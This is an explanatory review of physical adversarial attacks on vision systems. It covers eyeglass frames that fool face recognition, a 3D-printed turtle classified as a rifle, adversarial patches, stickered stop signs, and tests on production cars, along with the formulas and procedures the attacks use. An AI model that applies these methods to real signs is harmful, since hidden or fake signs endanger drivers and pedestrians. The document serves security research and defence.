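### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues used a narrower version of the idea in 2016 to fool face-recognition networks, which are classifiers whose labels are people's names. They printed patterned eyeglass frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses. The frames covered roughly 6.5% of the picture.

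To compute a pattern, they photographed the wearer with slightly different head positions and added up the network's loss over all the photographs. At each step, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, because glasses slip. One penalty discouraged sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record badly, and another discouraged colours the printer couldn't reproduce.

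Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in at least 80% of the photographs for every wearer and network. Each researcher also tried to pass as one randomly chosen person for each network. In four of these six attempts, the network identified the wearer as the chosen person in more than 87% of photographs, and in the other two it did so in about 16%.

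In one successful attempt, the smaller network identified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs. A system that required a minimum score before accepting an identity would have accepted the match in only 48.48% of them, and in none from the two weak attempts.

One researcher could not fool the smaller network with any photograph until he wore larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. He was the only person in the network's training set who wore glasses, and the team suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

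These tests all took place in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera and keeping a neutral expression. Those conditions may be realistic for a camera at an office door, but an altered road sign has to fool cameras under much more varied conditions.

### A turtle that a classifier takes for a rifle

Athalye and colleagues applied their method to solid objects. They changed the surface colours of a 3D model, but not its shape, so that Inception-v3 would give it a randomly chosen wrong label when it was viewed from any side.

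The loss has to pass back through the program that draws the object. This step was easier for Athalye's team than it later was for Alcorn and colleagues, who had trouble with it because they were adjusting the pose. Athalye's team adjusted the surface and used a new fixed pose each time. For a fixed pose, every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface plus a background, and the slope of a weighted sum is simple to calculate.

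"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested ten 3D models in simulation, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with a separate pattern for each of 20 target labels per model. On average, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of random poses, though the rate was much lower for some of the 200 patterns.

They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. Because colours varied from one print to the next, they designed the pattern to survive random colour errors as well as changes in lighting and camera noise. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it.

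| | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised plain prints of both objects every time. When it didn't give a patterned print the target label, it often chose a similar one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The pattern seems to have pushed the classifier towards a group of related labels.

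The turtle could face any direction, but the method didn't prepare it for large changes in distance. The simulated camera was always between 2.5 and 3 units away, whereas a sign looks eight times as wide to a camera in a car when the car approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. The attacker could also recolour the turtle's whole surface, which allows more freedom than adding a few stickers.

### A patch for any scene

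The turtle's pattern works only on that turtle. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a sticker that works beside almost any object. They averaged the loss over many photographs and over positions, sizes and rotations of the sticker, so the pattern couldn't depend on a particular scene. They also dropped the requirement that changes be hard to see, and let the sticker completely cover part of the image.

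In one demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana", with a score of 0.97. Once a printed sticker was also on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster", with a score of 0.99.

To test how much the attack depends on knowing the network, the researchers trained one patch against five ImageNet networks together, and others against four networks before testing them on the fifth. They tried each size of patch on 400 random pictures. For comparison, they also pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. It fooled the networks much less often than the computed patches did, so the patches don't work merely by showing the classifier a toaster.

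Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way people train classifiers. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object. They believe the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. If so, an object detector should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

The patch had some effect on a commercial phone app that the researchers hadn't designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They thought the effect might be weak partly because they hadn't adjusted the patch's colours for printing. They also advised anyone who printed the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, so it was far from working at every angle.

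Because the patch doesn't depend on the scene, one person can compute it and anyone else can print it. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), for example, used the same approach to compute patches against several networks at once. Researchers can use these patches to test how well other classifiers resist them.

### The four parts of Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues wanted to change a real, full-sized road sign with something that passers-by would take for vandalism. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, combines averaging over views with limits on where the pattern can go and what colours it can use. Write δ for the change at each point of the sign, f for the classifier, y* for the label that the attacker wants and J for the loss. The method looks for

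the δ that minimises λ × ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is the mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the permitted area, including any in the background. The mask can have any shape, and the researchers used one that looked like graffiti and another that looked like abstract art.

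The position of the mask affects how well the attack works. To find a good position, the researchers first ran the method with a mask that covered the whole sign and a penalty on the total absolute size of the changes. This penalty favours changing a few points a lot, so the changes gathered where the classifier was most sensitive. They then put the mask over those places and ran the method again with a penalty based on the squares of the changes.

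The first term in the formula, ‖M·δ‖, is this size penalty, and λ sets its weight. A high λ gives a faint pattern that may not fool the classifier, while a low λ gives a strong one that people will notice.

NPS is the non-printability score, which comes from Sharif and colleagues. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from that colour to every colour that the printer can produce:

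NPS(colour) = |colour − p₁| × |colour − p₂| × … × |colour − pₙ|

If the colour exactly matches a printable colour, one of these distances is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty. The method adds up the scores for all the colours in the pattern. Sharif's team got their list of printable colours by printing a large palette, photographing it, and reducing the photographed colours to 30 representative ones.

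The last term is the average loss over views. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign. Some are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are versions that a program has cropped, brightened or distorted. Tᵢ fits the stickers to each picture, so if the sign is turned, the stickers turn with it. When the search ends, the attacker prints the pattern, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign.

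Eykholt's team used real photographs to design the sticker, while Athalye's team simulated every view of the turtle, and this was the main difference between their methods. Eykholt's team argued that simulation can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye's team replied that photographing each object many times takes a lot of work, and that there is no obvious way to extend the approach to solid objects. Neither objection seems decisive, because both methods produced patterns that still fooled classifiers when photographed with a real camera.

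### Road signs from 5 to 40 feet

Eykholt's team built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguished the 17 most common signs in a set of American road-sign pictures and classified 91% of test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN learned from pictures of German signs and classified 95.7% correctly. The researchers had no German stop sign to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones.

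The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions. Five were at 5 feet, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees, and three were at 10 feet, at up to 30 degrees. The rest were between 15 and 40 feet, at no more than 15 degrees. LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered signs from every position.

For the moving tests, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it on a straight road. They began filming about 250 feet away and varied their speed between 0 and 20 miles per hour. They then cropped the sign from every tenth frame and ran the classifier on the cropped images.

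| What they altered | Classifier | Wanted label | Photographs | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
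| Poster of a right-turn sign, arrow only | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |

The posters replaced the sign's entire face with a subtly altered print, which gave the attacker a larger area to alter than stickers did. On the right-turn sign, the researchers changed only the arrow and raised λ to keep the change faint. The classifier was wrong from all 15 positions, but its top scores were often low, with a minimum of 0.13.

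The graffiti stickers failed from five positions, four of them 5 feet from the sign. Most of the wide-angle photographs were also taken from 5 feet, but angle can't fully explain the failures, because the stickers failed at 0 and 15 degrees from 5 feet and succeeded at both angles from 10, 15 and 20 feet. Beyond 5 feet, they worked in nine of ten photographs. A driver 5 feet from a stop sign should already have stopped, so the failures at that distance would do little to protect a car. In one of the five failures, the classifier answered "yield" instead of "stop", so it recognised the stop sign only four times.

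GTSRB-CNN's errors followed a less regular pattern. At an angle of 15 degrees, it classified the stickered stop sign correctly from 10 and 15 feet, with scores of 0.75 and 0.90. From 20 feet at the same angle, it classified the sign as Speed Limit 80 with a score of 0.97. The sticker can fail from some positions because the loss used to design it is averaged over many views.

Fifteen photographs is also a small sample. Each one changes the measured success rate by almost 7 percentage points. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out failures from other positions, because a sticker that failed from 18% of all such positions would still succeed in all 15 photographs about one time in twenty.

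The drives are directly relevant to Lu and colleagues' argument about voting, because a majority vote over frames protects a car only if the classifier reads most of them correctly. With the abstract stickers, the classifier read more than four frames in five as a speed limit sign, so a vote would have given the same wrong answer. Eykholt and colleagues also tried taking every fifteenth frame and saw no significant difference. But they made only two recordings for each test, and frames from the same drive resemble each other, so the percentages rest on less evidence than the number of frames suggests.

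### A microwave and a mug

Eykholt's team also attacked Inception-v3, a classifier they hadn't built. When they put a single sticker on a microwave oven, Inception-v3 classified the oven as a phone in nine of ten photographs, taken from 2 to 20 feet away.

The "cash machine" sticker on the coffee mug worked best at close range. The researchers photographed the mug from 14 positions between 8 and 32 inches away. The sticker failed four times, all at 24 inches or more, and the classifier called the mug a pitcher instead. The graffiti stickers had failed close up, so a sticker does not necessarily get weaker with distance.

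### White-box access and hand-cropped signs

The attacks on signs were white-box, and the researchers left open how well their stickers would work on a network they couldn't inspect. They suggested that an attacker could reverse engineer a close copy of a car's classifier, but they didn't try this. The toaster patch transferred poorly to the phone app, which shows that success on a known network may not carry over to others.

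Cropping the signs by hand also helped the attack, because it framed them like the pictures the researchers had used to compute the stickers. When they cropped the pictures more or less at random, keeping at least most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, down from 100% and 80%. The attack had originally succeeded by only a small margin in some pictures. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, for instance, LISA-CNN had scored Speed Limit 45 at 0.37 and Stop at 0.31, so a small shift in framing might have reversed the result.

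The looser crops did much less to prevent errors in general. LISA-CNN still mislabelled the sign 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100% of the time. GTSRB-CNN mislabelled only 13 out of 15 of the carefully cropped photographs, so loose cropping may cause errors by itself. Missing a stop sign is dangerous for a car whichever wrong label the classifier assigns.

Both sign classifiers were the researchers' own, and LISA-CNN was small even for 2017. The researchers also compared stickered signs with clean ones, not with signs that carried ordinary stickers of the same size. Covering part of a sign could cause some errors whatever the pattern. That could hardly explain why LISA-CNN chose the attackers' intended label in all 15 photographs, but it might account for some of the other wrong answers. By the time they published these results, Eykholt and colleagues had adapted the method to attack an object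 detector, which doesn't need signs to be cropped by hand.

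## Do adversarial signs fool the systems in real cars?

A car has to find a stop sign in a picture of a whole street before it can read the sign. Eykholt's team skipped that step in 2017 by cropping the signs out by hand, and other researchers soon asked whether the stickers would work without the cropping. Within a year, attacks had fooled some publicly available object detectors, but tests on production cars have given more mixed results.

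### The stop signs that detectors still found

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two public detectors on Eykholt's photographs and videos. They used YOLO, which divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes and labels in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found signs with posters or stickers about as well as they found ordinary stop signs. Eykholt's team then supplied the videos at full resolution, and the detectors did well on those too.

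Lu and colleagues thought that cropping had made the attack much easier. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes a distant sign look much like a near one, apart from some lost detail. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and its boxes are often inaccurate. A box commonly counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a box of the right size can be off by a third of the sign's width. The part of the detector that labels the sign therefore receives the pattern in varying positions, and Lu's team suspected that these shifts would disrupt the attack. YOLO also based each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, including some of the sign's surroundings.

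The test doesn't show that detectors resist attack in general. Eykholt's team had computed the stickers for two small classifiers, so Lu and colleagues were testing whether the stickers transferred to networks with a different design and different training pictures. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector. They thought a pattern that worked "just occasionally", from the right viewpoint, was more likely to exist than one that worked from every viewpoint.

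### Attacks computed for detectors

By the end of 2017, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had produced a stop sign that Faster R-CNN failed to detect. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the change to the sign was very large and that even people would find the sign hard to see because it had low contrast with the background.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their own method to YOLO v2. This version divides each picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. For each box, it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object and how likely that object is to be a stop sign, a person or any of 78 other things. It can report a stop sign if the probability passes a threshold in even one box, so an attacker has to suppress all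 of them. The researchers therefore used the highest probability in any box as the loss:

loss = max over all boxes b of P(stop sign in b)

The program adjusts the pattern to push this maximum below the threshold. As a camera approaches a sign, the sign gets larger in the image and moves from one cell to another, so the researchers also averaged over simulated changes in its size, position and perspective.

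One attack used a poster that covered the whole sign, and the other used a pair of stickers. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector failed to recognise the sign.

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | – | – |

The researchers computed the patterns for YOLO, so the results for Faster R-CNN show how well the attacks transfer to a different detector. Indoors, the poster worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLO. Outdoors, it worked on Faster R-CNN only about half as often as indoors, so a laboratory result can greatly overstate how well an attack transfers on a street. The attacks worked at up to 30 feet, and the team left tests from moving vehicles for later work.

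Chen and colleagues designed ShapeShifter to make Faster R-CNN report a particular wrong object. The detector may propose several overlapping regions around one sign, and the attack has to mislead the labelling stage in all of them. ShapeShifter therefore averages the loss over the proposed regions as well as over random sizes, rotations, positions and backgrounds. It changes only the red part of the sign so that people can still read the white lettering.

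The researchers photographed the printed signs from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their strongest "person" pattern made Faster R-CNN label the sign a person in 87% of these tests. They counted a test as a success only if "person" scored higher than every other label. They also filmed the signs from a moving car and report that the patterns consistently fooled the detector, but this test did not involve the car's own systems.

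Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, attacked the object detectors YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. They made real stop signs, cars and monitors go undetected, and made the detectors report stop signs, people and traffic lights that weren't there. For the false objects, they placed a small pattern inside a larger one, so that the outer pattern works from far away and the inner one works up close. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list a reported success rate of 60.5% for the attack that hides stop signs.

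Zhao and colleagues calculated success as a share of all the frames in a video. For a hiding attack, this can count frames in which the detector would have missed even a clean sign, perhaps because the sign was too far away. Even so, these studies together answer Lu's challenge. A physical pattern can fool a detector from many distances and angles, at least when the attacker can inspect that detector or a similar one, though an attacker usually can't inspect the detector in a car.

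### Early tests on production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, tested printed adversarial signs on a production car (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time couldn't recognise any others. They had no access to the car's network, so they computed patterns to fool their own classifiers and hoped these would also fool the car's. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work.

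To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, the team displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away. A second classifier labelled the photographs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the clean version. The team selected from these by hand and printed the chosen signs at full size. They had limited the patterns to shades of grey, so the changes looked more like wear or sun damage.

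They then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what its sign-recognition system reported. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. This rate applies only to signs that had passed the screening, but an attacker could screen signs the same way and would need only one that worked.

The 40% includes cases where the car read the speed the attackers wanted and cases where its sign-recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure when the car didn't react to a sign at all, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response, although the same response would be a success in a hiding attack. They didn't name the car or its camera hardware, so nobody outside the project can check whether the manufacturer later fixed the problem.

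Also in 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab published tests of a Tesla Model S with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the lab turned on the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. It also found that heavily blurring a lane marking could hide it from the lane-detection system, and that certain stickers on the road could create a false lane. Morgulis and colleagues add that the lab hadn't yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. Tesla responded that such tests weren't a realistic concern because a driver could take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

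In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported a much simpler trick, in which its researchers used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system read the sign as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to speed the car up. A newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's systems in new cars. The tape made the 3 look more like an 8, so a person glancing at the sign might have misread it too. The test is therefore weaker evidence about computed patterns, but it shows that a misread sign can change a car's speed, which the Harman test didn't.

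### Four cars and thirty combinations

Each of these projects tested a particular car, often with attacks its researchers had selected. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether published attacks would work on popular cars in general. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they didn't say which four, and called the cars C1 to C4.

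They used hiding attacks against stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They chose the three published methods that had already hidden signs from detectors other than those the attacks were computed for. Two were the 2018 attacks by Eykholt's and Zhao's teams. The third came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Jia, Lu and colleagues published in 2022 after a successful test on one unidentified car.

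None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They first tested the rebuilt attacks on the original detectors at the original distances. Eykholt's attack succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), Zhao's 84.5% (60.5%), and Jia's 98.7% (98.8%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

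The team couldn't inspect the cars' networks, so they computed each pattern for two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and a recent version of Faster R-CNN. They put up the signs on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They drove each car towards the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the speed limit there, and repeated every test three times.

An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the correct sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign should appear on the display before the car passes the real sign. The three cars that read speed limits showed a new limit only as they passed the sign, which makes sense because the limit begins there.

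One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both. These five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two surrogate models made 30 combinations. All the cars recognised clean signs on every run.

| Car and sign | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 |

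Two of the 30 tests succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. One used Eykholt's attack computed for Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao's computed for YOLO v5. Both worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for Eykholt's attack, 46.1% for Zhao's and 89.8% for Jia's, an average of 51.6%.

Success against academic detectors poorly predicted success against these cars. Jia's attack had by far the highest reported transfer rate and had already fooled a commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. Eykholt's attack had the lowest reported rate, yet the version computed for Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

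The overall 6.67% is a poor guide to any particular driver's risk. At least two published patterns hid a stop sign from C2 on every attempt, while none of the reported attacks succeeded against C3. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could choose a pattern that works on a common car, even if it fails on others.

Three runs per combination also leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that worked 63% of the time would fail all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that worked 37% of the time would succeed in all three just as often. The team said more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed.

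Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in American cars in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested only four models, each from a different brand. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

### How some cars remember signs

The reported 51.6% and the measured 6.67% are also based on different counts. The original papers mostly reported counts of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign, during which a car gets many chances to detect it.

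The researchers suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a clean sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there on every run, but C1 never did. C2 responded this way to both stop signs and speed limit signs.

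Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds. These three cars keep a sign until they pass its position, so their memory seems to depend on place instead of time. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. The shortest display they tried was one second, so a car may need even less time to store a sign.

If a car stores each sign it recognises, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because recognising the sign even once is enough for the car to store it. The same memory helps an appearing attack, because the false sign has to fool the car only once.

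### From single moments to a whole approach

Suppose the car can first detect a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v, and needs a time t to store a sign. It then has m = d / (v × t) separate chances to store it. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the probability that a hiding attack works at each chance, and a₁, a₂ and so on for an appearing attack. If success at one moment is independent of success at the others, then

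hiding success = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance works all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance works at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The hiding attack is therefore less likely to affect what the driver sees, even though its success rate per frame is nine times as high.

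Wang and colleagues prove that a hiding attack can never succeed more often than an appearing attack with the same success rate at each moment, because the hiding attack must work at every moment and the appearing attack only has to work once. If both attacks work half the time and the car has five chances to detect a sign, the hiding attack succeeds on 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack on 96.9%.

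The team then printed the attacks again, measured how often they fooled academic detectors at distances of up to 30 metres, and applied the formulas. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the calculated rate for a whole approach to the sign. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors that the researchers hadn't computed the patterns for.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
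|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao's | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia's | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Weakness over one stretch of road is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Eykholt's white-box attack hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would probably have missed the sign from farther away but recorded it at 5 to 10 metres.

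In Zhao's work, the white-box hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as the appearing attack. Over a whole approach, however, the success rate calculated with the formulas was higher for appearing (87.6%) than for hiding (45.1%). When the attacks were transferred to other models, the calculated rates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

Some technical improvements also matter less when success is measured over a car's whole approach instead of per frame. When Wang and colleagues added Zhao's nested pattern to Eykholt's appearing attack, the success rate per frame rose by 22 percentage points. The success rate over a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked at least once in nearly every approach.

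These calculated rates depend on numbers that nobody outside the car companies knows. Wang and colleagues averaged over storage times between 0.05 and 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. A longer storage time gives the car fewer chances to detect the sign, which raises the calculated success rate of a hiding attack. The moments also aren't independent, because a pattern that fools a detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, when the sign looks almost the same. In the extreme case, the hiding attack in the example would work either at every moment or at none, and it would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%.

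### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on the cars, but the results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well. The attacks fooled only C2, which remembers stop signs. None of the six combinations worked on C1, even though it doesn't remember stop signs. Wang and colleagues also point out that the calculated transfer rates, which average 12.6%, are far below the rates in the original papers.

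C1 must therefore have resisted the attacks for some other reason, most simply that the patterns didn't transfer to its network. The same could be true of C3 and C4, since a car that recognises an altered sign in every frame doesn't need memory to display it. The low overall rate could come from memory, failed transfer or both, and the display alone doesn't show which.

The scoring complicates the comparison slightly. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so the attack had to work throughout the approach, and even a brief display by C1 may have counted as a failure. With only one car of this type, it is hard to say how much this mattered.

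The team could adapt its memory test to separate the explanations. They could show a parked car an altered sign for one second from a fixed distance, take it away, and then drive past. If the car displayed the sign, it must have recognised it during that second. Repeating this at several distances would show where the pattern fools the car's own network, without access to its software.

The low speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs 0.22 seconds to store it. At 30 mph, the car covers that distance in about 2.2 seconds, which gives it ten chances, as in the example above. At 5 mph, it has sixty. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each chance would succeed on about 35% of approaches at 30 mph, but only about 0.2% at 5 mph. The rooftop tests could therefore underestimate the danger of hiding attacks at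 normal speeds, although blur and vibration might make the patterns less effective.

By the same calculation, the two successful attacks on C2 must have been very reliable. To have even a 50% chance of hiding a stop sign through sixty independent detection attempts, a pattern needs to work about 99% of the time at each one. Both patterns worked on all three approaches. Wang and colleagues don't know why C2 missed the signs so consistently, but they speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or may have been using an older design. They reported the weakness to the company, but their paper doesn't mention a fix.

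Maps don't seem to have helped the cars, since the researchers had put the signs up temporarily on a roof and no map could have included them.

Memory has a less obvious effect on attacks that change one sign into another, such as Eykholt's stop sign that a classifier read as Speed Limit 45. Wang and colleagues didn't test these attacks, but they point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the earlier reading stays, the attacker has to fool the car when it first detects the sign from far away. If the later reading replaces it, a false speed limit has to work at the last moment before the car passes. For a stop sign, the driver might see both signs or see the display switch between them.

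### Attacks from late 2025

Some recent work still tests road-sign classifiers on cropped pictures. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) compute a thin patch that follows the edge of a sign and matches its colours, leaving the numbers and arrows clear. On image files, the patches fooled four classifiers at peak rates between 80.1% and 92.0%. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone, and cropped the photos before classifying them. Lu's objection from 2017 applies here too. The result is evidence that an attack can be hard to notice, but it doesn't show that a car would misread the sign.

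A test on two production cars gave a very different result from Wang's. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an appearing attack called DiffSign. It uses a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. As the picture forms, DiffSign steers it towards something that a detector will report as a road sign, and uses CLIP to steer it away from giveaways such as the word "STOP". The results look like logos or street art. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, without touching a real sign.

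Ma and colleagues tested two cars, which they didn't name. They used a picture meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign on one, and a picture meant to pass for a children-crossing sign on the other. They placed the pictures in front of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each set-up, on a sunny afternoon. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory, so that one success couldn't carry over to the next. A passenger in the back watched the display, which showed the false signs on 97% of the passes overall.

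DiffSign's 97% and Wang's 6.67% measure different dangers. DiffSign only has to fool the car once, whereas the attacks Wang and colleagues tested had to keep a sign hidden throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues' calculation predicts such a high rate for an appearing attack that transfers even moderately well.

DiffSign also seems to transfer much better than older attacks. In a simulation with eight detectors, DiffSign pictures computed for YOLO v5 fooled the detectors 82.7% of the time on average. Zhao's appearing attack averaged 17.0%. It worked 98.6% of the time on YOLO v3, which Zhao's team had computed it for, but at most 20.4% on any other detector. An attacker who can't inspect a car's network would therefore do much better with DiffSign.

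Part of the reason may be that the pictures still resemble signs. Ma and colleagues left one feature at a time out of the description of a stop sign. Without the text, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign in the pictures, but the detector still did so 82% of the time. Without the usual shape, the detector's rate was 62%. The detector seems to depend more on shape and colour, and people more on the word. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign picture for a real sign and 41% thought they might see it in daily life. So the pictures are less conspicuous than older patterns, but most people would still find them odd.

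The car tests had no control, such as an ordinary logo with a similar shape and colour. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 97% comes from the computed pattern and how much from the system classifying anything that looks roughly like a sign as one. Knowing this would help engineers fix the system.

The attack on stop signs also depends on the light. On academic detectors outdoors, it worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day, 74.7% on a cloudy day and 47.8% at night. The speed limit attack stayed above 96% in all three conditions. Even at the night-time rate, a car that remembers the signs it detects would store the false stop sign about 96% of the time if it had five independent chances to detect it.

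For the real cars, Ma and colleagues report only what appeared on the display, not whether a false sign would cause an accident. Whether the car would brake depends on how much its sign-recognition system controls, and the driver's reaction depends on how much they trust the display. In simulation, a DiffSign picture made a self-driving system stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did, mainly because the software detected them too late.

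### Use outside research

Researchers ran all of the car tests described here, several of them in places where they couldn't harm other drivers. Morgulis and colleagues used a closed track, and Wang and colleagues made sure nobody could see their signs from a public road. Neither these papers nor Ma's describes anyone using a computed pattern maliciously on a public road.

That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the researchers were testing whether attacks work, not investigating crimes. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. A driver whose car failed to display a stop sign would have little reason to suspect stickers on the sign, and investigators would need both the sign and the car's recorded images to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

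## Which defences work against physical attacks?

No known defence protects a classifier from every sticker. Training on pictures with computer-generated stickers has worked well in small tests. Some newer methods can prove that no sticker below a certain size could change the classifier's answer on a given picture. Nearly all the measurements come from image files with stickers added by computer, so they show less about real signs seen by a moving camera.

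### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, a program attacks the network while it is still learning, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the attacked pictures their correct labels. Write J for the loss and δ for the change that the attacker makes to a picture x. The method looks for

the weights that minimise the average over pictures of [max over allowed δ of J(x + δ)]

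Training on unusual viewpoints uses the same method, with camera positions in place of δ. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) names two promising defences, adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label.

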